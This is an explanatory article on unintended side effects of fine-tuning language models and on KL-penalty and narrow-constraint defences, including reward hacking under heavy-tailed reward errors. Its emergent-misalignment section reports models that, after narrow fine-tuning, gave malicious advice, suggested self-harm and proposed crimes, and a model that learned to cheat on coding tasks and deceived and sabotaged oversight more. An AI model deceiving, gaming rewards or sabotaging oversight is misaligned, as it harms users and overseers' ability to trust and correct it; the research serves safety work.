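# Narrow constraints and KL anchoring as ways to prevent side effects of fine-tuning

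## What fine-tuning changes besides its target

Fine-tuning is the further training of a language model, usually on much less data than its original training used, to give it a skill, a style or a rule of conduct. For example, a law firm might fine-tune a general chat model on contracts, or a developer might fine-tune one to refuse requests for weapon designs. The training changes weights that the model uses for everything it does, so it often changes behaviour that nobody meant to change.

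Developers can limit the side effects of fine-tuning with two kinds of method. KL anchoring adds a penalty to the training objective when the model's output probabilities differ from those of a frozen earlier copy. A narrow constraint holds only chosen properties in place, such as the refusal rate, average answer length or the strength of an internal feature, and lets everything else change.

### How fine-tuning works

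A language model reads text as a series of tokens (words or pieces of words) and assigns a probability to every possible next token. Its weights, the billions of numbers in its matrices, determine those probabilities. Supervised fine-tuning supplies prompts x together with the desired answers y, and adjusts the weights to raise

$$\sum_{(x,y)}\sum_{t}\log P(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}),$$

the total log-probability of each answer token given everything before it. As Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, explains, this is the objective of the original pretraining with the prompt tokens left out, so that the model learns to write answers and not questions. Before such training, a model that receives the question "What is the capital of France?" may carry on with similar questions about Germany and Italy. Afterwards it answers Paris.

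In reinforcement learning (RL), the model writes its own answers, a scorer gives each one a number called the reward, and the update makes high-scoring answers more probable and low-scoring ones less probable. The scorer may be a second model that has learned to predict human preferences, or a program that checks whether a sum is correct. In RL terminology, the language model is a policy, written π.

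Either kind of training can change all the weights, but many people use a cheaper method, low-rank adaptation or LoRA, which Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, introduced. LoRA freezes each original weight matrix W₀ and trains a correction beside it:

$$W = W_0 + BA,$$

where B has only r columns and A only r rows. The number r is the rank. A matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns holds about 16.8 million numbers, while a rank-16 correction to it holds 131,072, under one percent. B starts at zero, so the model begins training exactly as it was. LoRA limits the form of the change to the weights. It does not limit which prompts the change affects, because the correction acts on every input that passes through the layer.

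The reference model is a frozen model, usually the one training started from, that serves as a comparison for the fine-tuned model. With LoRA, keeping it takes almost no extra memory, because switching off the LoRA correction restores the reference model.

### KL divergence

The usual measure of how far the two models have come apart is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For a prompt x it is

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})=\sum_y \pi(y\mid x)\,\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}.$$

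To compute the KL divergence, we take the logarithm of the ratio of the fine-tuned model's probability to the original model's for each possible answer, then average these logarithms using the fine-tuned model's probabilities as weights. The unit is the nat if the logarithms are natural. The divergence is zero when the two distributions are equal and positive otherwise.

Suppose a prompt has only two outcomes, refusal and compliance. The reference model refuses with probability 0.9 and the fine-tuned model with probability 0.5. The KL divergence of the fine-tuned model from the reference model is 0.5 ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.1), or about −0.29 + 0.80 = 0.51 nats. Swapping the two models in the formula gives 0.37, so KL divergence is not a true distance, although practitioners often call it one. The gap between the two directions grows if the reference model complies only once in a thousand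 times, when the first direction gives 2.76 nats and the second 0.69. RL penalties normally use the first direction, which heavily penalizes putting probability where the reference model put very little.

The formula uses only the probabilities of the outcomes, not their meanings. The same probabilities would give the same 0.51 nats if the outcomes were the spellings "colour" and "color". Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2026), in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, describe the penalty as agnostic to the type of behaviour change. This is useful when nobody knows what might go wrong, but inconvenient when the owner wants a large change.

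Real prompts have too many possible answers to sum over, so in practice one samples answers from the fine-tuned model and records the difference between the two models' log-probabilities for each. One then averages these differences, first over the answers to each prompt and then over a set of prompts, called the anchor prompts.

### Side effects, watched and unwatched

The intended change is the change in behaviour that the model's owner wants from fine-tuning. A side effect is a change that the owner did not aim for and would reject. The definition includes the owner's view because many unintended changes are harmless, and owners can differ about the same change. For example, shorter answers may suit one law firm and annoy another. A behaviour is monitored if a constraint covers it or an evaluation measures it during training, and unmonitored otherwise.

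In *CapTrack*, Thede, Winzeck and colleagues (2026) trained a Qwen 3 model with 80 billion parameters on legal data. Its score rose by 0.4 percent on MMLU-Pro, a standard knowledge test, and by 0.7 percent on a test of following instructions, but its performance across languages fell by 16.4 percent. A team that checked only the first two scores would have missed this drop. Even tests of a model's character can miss many changes. *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (2026) describes an edited model whose answers on standard persona tests barely changed, although a search through its free-form text confirmed dozens of systematic differences.

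Lost capabilities are the oldest kind of side effect. Machine-learning researchers call the loss catastrophic forgetting, and they measure it by subtraction. *Preference Data Selection for Mitigating the Alignment Tax in Large Language Models* (2026) defines it as

$$F(\pi)=C(\pi_{\text{ref}})-C(\pi),$$

where C is the average score on a set of general benchmarks. When the training was for safety, the same kind of difference goes by the name of alignment tax, as in *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026). Since C is an average over tests that somebody picked, a gain on one can cancel a loss on another, and an ability outside the list does not count at all.

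The losses can be severe. Lambert recounts an experiment by Chu and colleagues (2025) in which a model was trained to navigate city streets using absolute directions such as north and east, and then had to use left and right. Before training, the model got 80.8 percent of the left-and-right steps correct. It got 1.3 percent after supervised fine-tuning and 91.8 percent after RL. Thede and colleagues, who worked with seven models, also found that the training method matters. In a controlled comparison, supervised training on instructions lowered performance by about 12.7 percent on average across capabilities, while direct preference optimization, which trains on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, lowered it by about 2.7 percent. Some apparent losses are recoverable. *Continual Learning in Transition* (2026), a survey, cites work on "spurious forgetting", in which the model retains the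 knowledge but has stopped applying it to the task.

Fine-tuning can also weaken a model's refusals, even when the training data contains nothing harmful. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports that LoRA training on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, substantially reduced the safety of Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, though by less than training on harmful examples did.

In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) found mixed effects. They trained four small models on five harmless datasets, gave each model 1,840 unsafe requests, and used an automatic classifier to judge the answers. Training on the same maths problems raised the share of harmful answers from 5.1 to 6.9 percent for the Llama model but lowered it from 27.0 to 8.5 percent for Qwen-3-4B. Harmfulness generally rose during the first one or two passes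 through the data and then fell. Whether the Llama model ended up safer or less safe than it began depended on the benchmark.

The worst reported figure, 48.7 percent for Qwen-3-4B after fine-tuning on multiple-choice science questions, seems to be due in large part to a measurement error. Models trained on that data answered everything with a single letter, and the classifier marked many of those letters as unsafe. Fine-tuning on harmless data can evidently weaken refusals, but it does not do so reliably. A reported drop in refusals is hard to interpret without knowing which benchmark and judge were used.

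### Emergent misalignment

Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code in which every answer contained a security flaw. The model learned to write insecure code, but it also began to give malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming. It suggested self-harm in reply to an everyday lifestyle question and expressed racist and sexist views. Researchers use the term emergent misalignment for broad harmful behaviour that appears after fine-tuning on harmful examples from one narrow domain. *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* reports that experts surveyed before the finding was published had not predicted it.

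Training on data other than insecure code can also cause broad misalignment. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) wrote sets of wrong advice in eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance, and training GPT-4o on any one set made it broadly misaligned. When a user asked the model trained on bad car advice for ways to make money quickly, it proposed robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme. Correct advice in the same fields had no such effect. Reinforcement learning that rewarded wrong answers also caused broad misalignment. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) repeated the insecure-code experiment on GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and two Qwen models, and alignment scores fell in all four. Harmless data can also change behavior beyond the training task. *Behavioral Couplings* (2026) cites an experiment in which training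 on outdated bird names led a model to behave more generally as if it were living in the nineteenth century.

Wang and colleagues found no broad misalignment in a model that had learned to cheat on real coding tasks, although it deceived more and sabotaged oversight more. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) did reproduce broad misalignment but found it sensitive to superficial properties of the data. In its experiments, a few good examples seemed to cure a misaligned model, but most of the apparent improvement came from a difference in response length. The phenomenon is real, but estimates of its size from any one experiment may be unreliable.

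### Why a change in one domain reaches others

A model has no separate set of weights for code and another for advice about boredom. The same matrices process both. LoRA at rank one makes the consequence easy to see, because the whole correction is then one column b times one row a. When an internal signal x enters the layer, the output moves by

$$b\,(a\cdot x),$$

always in the direction b, and by an amount that depends on how closely x lines up with a. Training chooses a and b to suit the coding prompts. If a question about boredom produces a signal that also overlaps with a, the answer to it moves as well. *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* showed that a single rank-one adapter is enough to induce emergent misalignment.

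The training loss doesn't prevent this because it measures only performance on the training examples. A model that writes insecure code but is otherwise decent can fit those examples as well as a model that is malicious everywhere. Which one training produces depends on which is easier to reach from the starting weights. Kaczér and colleagues cite a finding by Soligo and colleagues (2026) that general misalignment requires a smaller change to the weights than narrow misalignment and is the more stable solution.

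Measurements inside the models mostly support this account. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) compared activations before and after narrow fine-tuning. They found that activations shifted in substantially overlapping directions on training prompts and unrelated evaluation prompts. Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal signals into separate features, and identified one they named the "toxic persona". Adding this feature to the original GPT-4o made the model misaligned, and subtracting it from the misaligned models suppressed the behaviour. *An Emergent Mirage*, however, found only limited evidence for stable internal signatures.

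Ordinary forgetting, where the new training wipes out the old safety training, is a rival explanation for emergent misalignment, but it is unlikely to be the full one. Harmless data can also produce a little of the effect, which supports the forgetting explanation. But Wang and colleagues reran the supervised experiments on a version of GPT-4o that had never had safety training to refuse harmful requests. That version had little to forget, yet it became about as misaligned as the normal one.

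### What a constraint compares, and where

People call constraints on fine-tuning "broad" or "narrow" in two senses that are easy to confuse, though a constraint can be broad in one and narrow in the other. The first sense concerns what the constraint compares. KL divergence compares the whole output distribution, so any change in any token's probability adds to it, while a cap on the refusal rate compares one number. The second sense concerns which prompts the comparison covers or, for an agent that acts over many steps, which states of its environment.

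| | On a few kinds of prompt | On many kinds of prompt |
|---|---|---|
| **Whole output distribution** | KL divergence on coding prompts only | KL divergence on a wide sample of user requests |
| **A chosen quantity** | Refusal rate on one list of harmful requests | Average answer length over all traffic |

A KL penalty can therefore compare the models' entire output distributions, but only on a very narrow set of inputs. Kaczér and colleagues tested a penalty of this type, computed on the fine-tuning data itself. In the insecure-code experiment, such a penalty would directly constrain the code, which is what the fine-tuning is meant to change. It would not be computed on the question about boredom, so any protection there would have to come indirectly, through the same shared weights through which the damage spread.

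Limiting KL divergence on the new task's prompts may well give some protection against side effects. Lambert reports work by Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2026), who measured the KL divergence between the starting model and the trained model on prompts from the new task alone. It predicted how much the model forgot of its earlier tasks, with an R² of 0.96. However, they tracked lost performance on earlier tasks, and a model can keep all its skills and still start giving users malicious answers.

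## How a KL penalty to the reference model works

In reinforcement learning, the reward alone gives training no reason to preserve the rest of the model's behaviour. KL anchoring adds such a reason. For each prompt, training now maximizes

$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(y)]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}),$$

the average reward r of the model's answers minus β times the KL divergence from the reference model. The number β works as an exchange rate between nats and reward. With β = 0.1, a change that costs 2 nats pays off only if it raises the average reward by more than 0.2. Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, credit Jaques and colleagues with first using such a penalty on sequence models in 2017, and Ziegler and colleagues with bringing it to language models trained on human preferences in 2019.

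### The optimum

The best possible policy under this objective has a simple formula. Take the reference model's probability for each answer, multiply it by exp(r(y)/β), and divide by a constant Z so that the results sum to one:

$$\pi^*(y)=\frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta},\qquad Z=\sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}.$$

The proof takes two steps. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives r(y) = β[ln π\*(y) − ln π_ref(y) + ln Z]. If we put this into the objective, the terms in π_ref cancel and leave

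$$J(\pi)=\beta\ln Z-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*).$$

Z does not depend on the policy being trained, and a KL divergence is never negative, so J is largest only when π equals π\*. In *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, Dymetman (2026) uses this identity to describe the procedure as matching a target distribution, where the reward and β serve only to define the target.

Dividing the formula for one answer by the formula for another removes Z:

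$$\frac{\pi^*(y_1)}{\pi^*(y_2)}=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2)}\;e^{(r(y_1)-r(y_2))/\beta}.$$

When β is very large, the exponential is close to one, so the optimum is close to the reference model. A very small β puts almost all the probability on the answers with the highest reward. Whatever β is, two answers with the same reward keep the ratio of probabilities they had in the reference model.

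On the training prompts, the ideal optimum changes the relative rates of two kinds of answer only if the scorer rewards them differently. So if a side effect shows up there, either the scorer rewarded it, as when a reward model happens to give long answers higher scores, or training didn't reach the optimum. The second is quite possible, because the formula for the optimum assumes that the probability of every answer can be set separately, which a network with shared weights doesn't allow. The formula also doesn't apply to prompts where training computes neither a reward nor a penalty.

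### The Bayesian reading

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) point out in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* that the optimum has the form of Bayes' rule. The reference model is the prior, exp(r/β) is the evidence, and the optimum is the posterior. Suppose the reward is the logarithm of the probability that a text is inoffensive, and β is 1. Then exp(r) is that probability, and the optimum is the distribution of the reference model's texts given that they are inoffensive. Setting β to one half squares the evidence, as if two independent judges had given the same verdict. A small β is therefore equivalent to counting the reward many times.

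In this reading, training is variational inference, which adjusts a tractable distribution to be as close as possible to a posterior that is hard to compute. The penalized objective is the lower bound that such methods usually maximize.

In the Bayesian view, the penalty is useful even when the reward is accurate. Without it, the policy that maximizes reward puts all its probability on the single best answer, or splits it among answers tied for best. Korbak and colleagues point out that this would happen even with a perfect reward and perfect exploration. A model that answers every request for a poem with the same highest-scoring poem is not useful, even if the poem is excellent. They cite cases in translation, summarization, dialogue and code generation where maximizing reward without the penalty made outputs less fluent and less varied.

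Fine-tuning with a KL penalty can fail in two ways. The target distribution may be wrong because of a bad reward, reference model or β, or training may fail to reach a target that is right.

Korbak and colleagues concede that the Bayesian account gives little guidance on choosing β and does not explain why, in one well-known set of experiments, reward grew roughly with the square root of the KL divergence.

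### The two directions of KL

The penalty above is the reverse KL divergence, KL(π‖π_ref), which averages over the fine-tuned model's answers. The forward divergence, KL(π_ref‖π), uses the reference model's answers instead.

A reverse KL penalty mainly discourages new behaviour, while a forward penalty mainly discourages the loss of old behaviour. Suppose the reference model swears in 1 percent of its answers, and fine-tuning removes the swearing without changing the relative probabilities of its other answers. The reverse divergence is −ln 0.99, or about 0.01 nats. The forward divergence is infinite, because the fine-tuned model gives zero probability to answers that the reference model sometimes gives. Now suppose fine-tuning raises the frequency of a behaviour from one answer in a billion to 90 percent. The reverse divergence is about 18.3 nats, and the forward divergence is only about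 2.3 nats.

The forward penalty also has a different optimum. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, derive it as

$$\pi^*_{\text{fwd}}(y)=\frac{\beta\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}{\Lambda-r(y)},$$

where Λ is a constant, larger than any reward, that makes the probabilities sum to one. Rewards no longer enter through an exponential, but an answer whose reward comes close to Λ can still gain an enormous amount of probability.

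The RLHF Book's *Lecture 10* explains that minimizing the supervised fine-tuning loss is the same as minimizing the forward KL divergence from the training data to the model, whereas RL with the penalty minimizes a reverse KL divergence from the model to the reweighted reference. The supervised loss contains no term for the reference model unless someone adds a penalty.

### Tokens, estimators and gradients

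The probability of an answer is the product of its token probabilities, so the logarithm of the ratio between the two models is a sum:

$$\ln\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}=\sum_{t}\big[\ln\pi(y_t\mid h_t)-\ln\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t\mid h_t)\big],$$

where h_t stands for the prompt and all the answer's tokens before position t.

The KL divergence over whole answers is the sum of the divergences at each token, averaged over the answers that the fine-tuned model writes. An average of 0.01 nats per token adds up to 5 nats over a 500-token answer, so readers need to know whether a reported KL figure is per token or per answer. All figures below are per answer.

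Training code estimates the divergence from sampled answers. The simplest estimator, K1, is the log-ratio itself. Another, K3, uses the inverse ratio ρ = π_ref/π at each token and computes

$$\rho-1-\ln\rho.$$

In the earlier example, where the refusal rate falls from 0.9 to 0.5, K1 gives −0.59 for a sampled refusal and 1.61 for a sampled compliance, while K3 gives 0.21 and 0.81. Both average to the correct divergence, 0.51 nats. Many programmers prefer K3 because it is never negative and varies less here.

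A correct estimate of the divergence can still give the wrong gradient, the direction in which training moves the weights. Changing the weights changes both the value of the estimate for each sampled answer and which answers the model will sample, and the full gradient is the sum of these two effects. Subtracting the estimate from the reward accounts only for the effect on sampling, while adding it to the loss and having the software differentiate it accounts only for the effect on the value.

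For K1, the effect on the value averages to exactly zero, because probabilities must sum to one and raising the log-probability of some answers lowers that of others. K1 therefore gives the right gradient in the reward, but in the loss it adds only noise and no penalty. K3 doesn't give the right gradient in either place alone. Shah and colleagues tested all four combinations on Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, training on competition maths problems with β from 0.05 to 1.

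| Estimator and place | Average gradient | Training |
|---|---|---|
| **K1 in the reward** | Correct | Stable |
| **K1 in the loss** | Zero | Unstable at several values of β |
| **K3 in the reward** | Biased | Partial or complete collapse at every β |
| **K3 in the loss** | That of a forward divergence at each token | Stable |

GRPO, the widely used RL algorithm behind the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, popularized K3 in the loss. A developer who uses GRPO may believe that the penalty is a reverse KL divergence, but its gradient is closer to that of a forward KL divergence. This difference affected test scores. At β = 0.05, the Qwen model scored 6 percent higher on maths and 19 percent higher on college science questions with K1 in the reward than with K3 in the loss. The Llama model scored 16 and 4 percent higher (all differences are relative). These scores measure capability, so they don't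 show which version better prevents other side effects.

When training uses answers sampled from an older copy of the model, as large asynchronous systems do, none of the four combinations gives an unbiased gradient. *On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studies which weights would correct each variant. Shah and colleagues found that, even in this setting, K1 in the reward and K3 in the loss both stabilized runs that were unstable without any penalty.

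### What a change costs

The formula for the optimum lets us calculate how small β must be for a given change. Suppose that answers either show some behaviour or do not, and that showing it earns an extra reward of Δ. If the behaviour has rate p in the reference model and rate q at the optimum, then

$$\frac{q}{1-q}=\frac{p}{1-p}\;e^{\Delta/\beta}.$$

The penalized optimum multiplies the odds of the behaviour by exp(Δ/β). For a behaviour to go from 1 percent to 90 percent, its odds must rise from 1/99 to 9, a factor of 891. The natural logarithm of 891 is 6.79, so with a reward gap Δ of 1, β can be at most 1/6.79, or about 0.147. If the behaviour starts at one in a billion, its odds must rise by a factor of about nine billion to reach 90 percent, and β can be at most about 0.044.

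| Starting rate | Largest β that allows 90 percent | Lowest KL cost of reaching 90 percent |
|---|---|---|
| **50 percent** | 0.455 | 0.37 nats |
| **10 percent** | 0.228 | 1.76 nats |
| **1 percent** | 0.147 | 3.82 nats |
| **One in a billion** | 0.044 | 18.3 nats |

The starting rate falls by a factor of ten million between the last two rows, but β has to fall only by a factor of about 3.4. So if the scorer rewards a very rare behaviour, a reverse penalty is a weaker barrier to it than one might expect. In practice, the behaviour's rarity often gives more protection than the penalty does, because RL has to sample a behaviour before it can reinforce it, and a model that shows it once in a billion answers will probably never produce it during training.

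The table also shows that the same β can allow a change in one model and prevent it in another that starts from a lower rate. The effect of β also depends on the scale of the rewards, since doubling all the rewards has the same effect on the optimum as halving β. Dymetman proposes that developers choose the target rate q instead of choosing β directly, estimate p from a batch of the reference model's answers, and calculate β from p and q.

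The right-hand column comes from a lower bound on the divergence:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})\;\ge\; q\ln\frac{q}{p}+(1-q)\ln\frac{1-q}{1-p}.$$

The bound holds because the total divergence is the sum of two parts. The first comes from the change in how often the behaviour occurs, and it equals the right-hand side. The second comes from changes in the relative probabilities of answers within each group, those that show the behaviour and those that do not. It cannot be negative, and it is zero if these relative probabilities stay the same. The bound depends only on the two distributions, so it applies to any kind of fine-tuning, not just RL.

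Raising the rate of a behaviour from 1 percent to 99 percent requires a KL divergence of at least 4.50 nats. Raising the rate of a rare harm from 0.1 percent to 1 percent can require as little as 0.014 nats, about 320 times less. A KL limit that allows the first change therefore also allows the second. Even if the intended change brings the divergence close to the limit, a remaining margin of a few hundredths of a nat is enough for the rare harm to become ten times as common. If the intended change fails and the harm accounts for all 4.50 nats, the harm's rate could rise from 0.1 percent to more than 70 percent.

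KL divergence does not depend on what the outputs mean, so a model that gives instructions for making poisons ten times as often can receive a smaller penalty than one that adds a new style of greeting to every answer.

### What a small divergence rules out

When the divergence is small, it gives a guarantee that no narrow constraint can match. Pinsker's inequality, a standard result in information theory, limits how far the rate of any behaviour can move:

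$$|q-p|\;\le\;\sqrt{\tfrac12\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})}.$$

At 0.02 nats, the right-hand side is 0.1, so the rate of any behaviour can change by at most 10 percentage points on the prompts measured. This bound applies to flattery, insults, leaked passwords and anything else detectable by reading the answer, even if nobody listed it in advance.

The guarantee weakens quickly as the budget grows, and at 2 nats, where the right-hand side reaches 100 points, it no longer rules anything out. Installing a behaviour that the reference model almost never shows takes several nats on the prompts where it should appear, so the guarantee rules out nothing there. It is more useful when a developer wants to remove a rare behaviour. Eliminating one with a rate of 1 percent takes only 0.01 nats, as in the swearing example, and at that level no other behaviour's rate can change by more than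 about 7 points.

Even at 0.02 nats, the guarantee is less reassuring for rare harms than for common behaviours. A behaviour with a rate of 50 percent can move by about 10 points. A harm with a rate of 0.1 percent can rise only to about 1.2 percent, which is a small change in points but a twelvefold increase. Whether a model's owner can accept that increase depends on the harm.

Averaging over prompts weakens the guarantee further. If the KL averages 0.02 nats over a set of anchor prompts, the average rate of a behaviour over that set can move by at most 10 percentage points, but the rate on a single kind of prompt may move much more. A behaviour could go from 1 to 99 percent on one prompt in every 225, and the average KL would still be 0.02 nats. The choice of prompts, which the next section covers, therefore matters as much as the size of the budget.

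### Heavy-tailed reward errors

People often justify the penalty as a defence against errors in the reward. A learned reward is accurate mostly for answers like those it was trained on, so keeping the model close to the reference should keep the reward reliable. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that this defence can fail completely.

The reward is modeled as U = V + X, where V is the true value of an answer and X is the scorer's error. The result depends on how often very large errors occur. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding t shrinks more slowly than any exponential as t grows, as with the sizes of earthquakes or fortunes. It is light-tailed if that probability shrinks at least exponentially fast, as with human height.

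If the reward is heavy-tailed under the reference model, some policies have an arbitrarily high average reward and an arbitrarily small KL divergence from that model. Suppose that the reference model's answers exceed a score of t with probability 1/t³, so that one answer in a trillion scores above 10,000. A policy could produce such answers five times in ten thousand and keep the relative probabilities of all other answers the same. Because answers above 10,000 score 15,000 on average, the overall average would rise by about 7.5, from 1.5 to 9, with a KL divergence of less than 0.01 nats. A policy that instead favors scores above a million can achieve the same gain with a divergence of about 0.00014 nats, and the divergence needed keeps shrinking as the threshold rises.

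If the true value V is light-tailed, its average cannot move far when the divergence is close to zero. The model then earns a very high reward while being no more useful than the reference model. This is consistent with Pinsker's inequality, because almost all the answers stay the same and the high reward comes from a few extremely overrated ones. The result mainly makes a high reward less reliable as evidence of improvement, even when the KL divergence is low. If harm is heavy-tailed, then by the same arithmetic expected harm can grow without limit at a tiny divergence, through answers that are very rare and very damaging.

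The result is better when errors are light-tailed. Kwa and colleagues show that if X and V are independent and both light-tailed, and V has no upper limit, the true value at the optimum grows without limit as β falls. They acknowledge that the independence assumption is doubtful, since the features that fool a reward model may also make answers worse. They suggest this is why earlier experiments found that too much optimization lowered true quality.

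They found little sign of heavy tails in existing reward models. They scored 30,000 random token sequences with a small model based on Pythia 1.4B and with Starling 7B-alpha, and used Starling to score 16,000 texts written by a Llama chat model. The reward distributions looked light-tailed, apart from an ambiguous result for Starling on random tokens. They then searched for token sequences that Starling overrates. If a model gave the best one they found as 1 percent of its answers, its KL divergence from the reference model would rise by 13.35 nats and its average reward by only 0.026. A stronger search might find more exploitable sequences, and later reward models may behave differently.

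A reward with an upper limit also rules the problem out, because it cannot have a heavy upper tail. A program that gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one therefore avoids this particular failure. Kwa and colleagues warn that capping a reward can introduce other errors if the true stakes are unbounded. For example, a trading agent with a capped reward would have no incentive to avoid huge losses.

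### Why the optimum can lack diversity

Models trained with RL often give less varied answers than the models they started from, an unwanted side effect for anyone who wants several hypotheses or several drafts of a story. GX-Chen and colleagues argue that a KL penalty to the reference model often doesn't prevent this, because the optimum of the penalized objective is itself often narrow. In those cases, even perfect training would reduce variety.

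Part of the reason is the exponential in the formula. Suppose two answers are equally likely in the reference model and their rewards differ by 0.1. With β = 0.001, reportedly a common setting, the optimal policy makes the higher-reward answer more than 10⁴³ times as likely as the other. Reward models are rarely precise enough for a gap of 0.1 to justify such a large ratio.

Giving answers equal rewards does not restore variety either, because their relative probabilities stay the same as in the reference model. If the reference model produces one correct proof a thousand times as often as another, the optimal policy does too, and lowering β does not change this. When rewards differ, β can change which answer is more likely. In one of the paper's simulations, a familiar answer has reward 0.75 and a less familiar one has reward 1, with log-probabilities of −4.05 and −5.95 in the reference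 model. The optimal policy favours the familiar answer when β is above 0.132 and the higher-reward answer when β is below it.

They also trained Qwen2.5-3B to output either 1 or 2, with the same reward for each. Across a range of β values, all but one of the ordinary runs produced a model that gave only one of the two answers, usually 1, which the starting model already preferred. This is more loss of variety than their formula predicts. At the optimum, the two numbers should keep their original ratio, so something in the training itself must have added to the loss of variety.

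Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, offer one explanation of mode collapse. In their analysis, the size of the update for an answer is proportional to how often the model already gives it. While the model still makes some mistakes, two equally good answers both become more likely, but the more common one gains faster, so its lead keeps growing. In their view, the KL penalty only opposes this pressure, and it needs careful tuning to overcome it.

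Dymetman gives another explanation, based on what the model can represent. If correct answers get a reward of 1 and wrong ones get 0, the optimum for very small β is the reference model with its wrong answers removed and its correct ones kept in their original proportions. A real network may be unable to represent that distribution, but it can easily memorize one correct answer. In his toy example, nine of the 27 possible three-symbol sequences are correct, and the model predicts each symbol from only the previous one. At β = 0.1, the trained model put 97 percent of its probability on a single sequence, although the same model could have come much closer to the ideal distribution. He presents this as a qualitative prediction for large models, not a proof.

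Researchers disagree about how much the direction of the KL divergence contributes to the loss of diversity. Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues (2026), in *Whatever Remains Must Be True*, attribute the loss to the reverse KL divergence between the model and its target, which favours concentrating on a few likely regions. GX-Chen and colleagues think the direction matters less than β and the rewards. The two positions make different assumptions about whether the model is flexible enough to reach its target. If it is, either direction leads there and only the shape of the target matters. Otherwise, the direction determines which parts of the target the model misses.

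GX-Chen and colleagues support their position by changing only the rewards. They raise the reward of each good answer that is rare in the reference model by just enough to make all good answers equally likely at the optimum. In the test with two numbers, many runs then gave 1 and 2 almost equally often under either direction of the penalty. The gains were smaller when Qwen3-1.7B answered open-ended questions. With the reverse penalty, the average number of distinct answers rose from 3.88 to 4.14, which is within the margin of error, and one of the other measures of diversity fell slightly. The method preserves variety by cancelling the penalty's pull toward the reference model's preferences among good answers, so those preferences are lost.

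## Which prompts the KL penalty is measured on

When a developer adds KL anchoring to supervised fine-tuning, the training loss has two parts:

$$L(\pi)=-\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\in T}\big[\ln\pi(y\mid x)\big]+\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{x\in A}\big[\mathrm{KL}(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x))\big].$$

Here T is the set of training examples and A is the set of anchor prompts. A prompt outside A adds nothing to the second part, however much the model's answer to it changes, and Pinsker's bound does not limit that change.

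Prompts outside A may still gain some protection, because the model uses the same weights for them. With the rank-one LoRA correction, b(a·x), a strong penalty on an anchor prompt pushes a·x toward zero, where x is that prompt's signal. If another prompt's signal is a weighted sum of anchor signals, its a·x is also close to zero. Any part of a signal that the anchors do not share can still change the output.

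Suppose signals have three components, the training prompt's signal is (1, 1, 1), and learning the task requires a·x = 1 there. The smallest such vector is a = (⅓, ⅓, ⅓). Now add an anchor prompt with signal (0, 1, 0), where a·x must be 0. The smallest vector that meets both conditions is (½, 0, ½). For a prompt similar to the anchor, with signal (0, 1, 0.2), the product falls from 0.4 to 0.1. For an unprotected prompt with signal (0, 0, 1), which has nothing in common with the anchor, it rises from 0.33 to 0.5. Real networks have thousands of components and many nonlinear layers, so only experiments can show how well an anchor protects other prompts.

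Developers have three main choices of anchor prompts.

| Anchor prompts | What the penalty holds directly | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| **The training prompts** | Answers on the new task | Covers nothing else, and opposes the intended change |
| **A small chosen set** | Behaviour that somebody thought to include | Leaves out behaviour unlike the set |
| **A wide general sample** | A little of everything | Presses only weakly on rare kinds of prompt |

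### The training prompts

RL usually measures the KL penalty on its training prompts, because it has already sampled answers to them. This limits side effects elsewhere only if a model that changes less on the new task also changes less on everything else. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) studied that relationship. The R² of 0.96 that Lambert cites comes from the paper's simplest experiment.

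"RL's Razor" compares how much models forget after supervised fine-tuning and after RL without a KL penalty. The researchers trained Qwen 2.5 3B separately on maths, chemistry questions and software tool use, and trained OpenVLA 7B, a model that controls a robot arm, to pick up a can. For each task, they trained many models with each method, using different settings. They then tested the language models on six unrelated benchmarks and the robot on opening and closing drawers. RL improved the new skill with almost no loss of the old ones. Supervised fine-tuning reached similar scores on the new task but caused much larger losses, which were most severe after training on maths.

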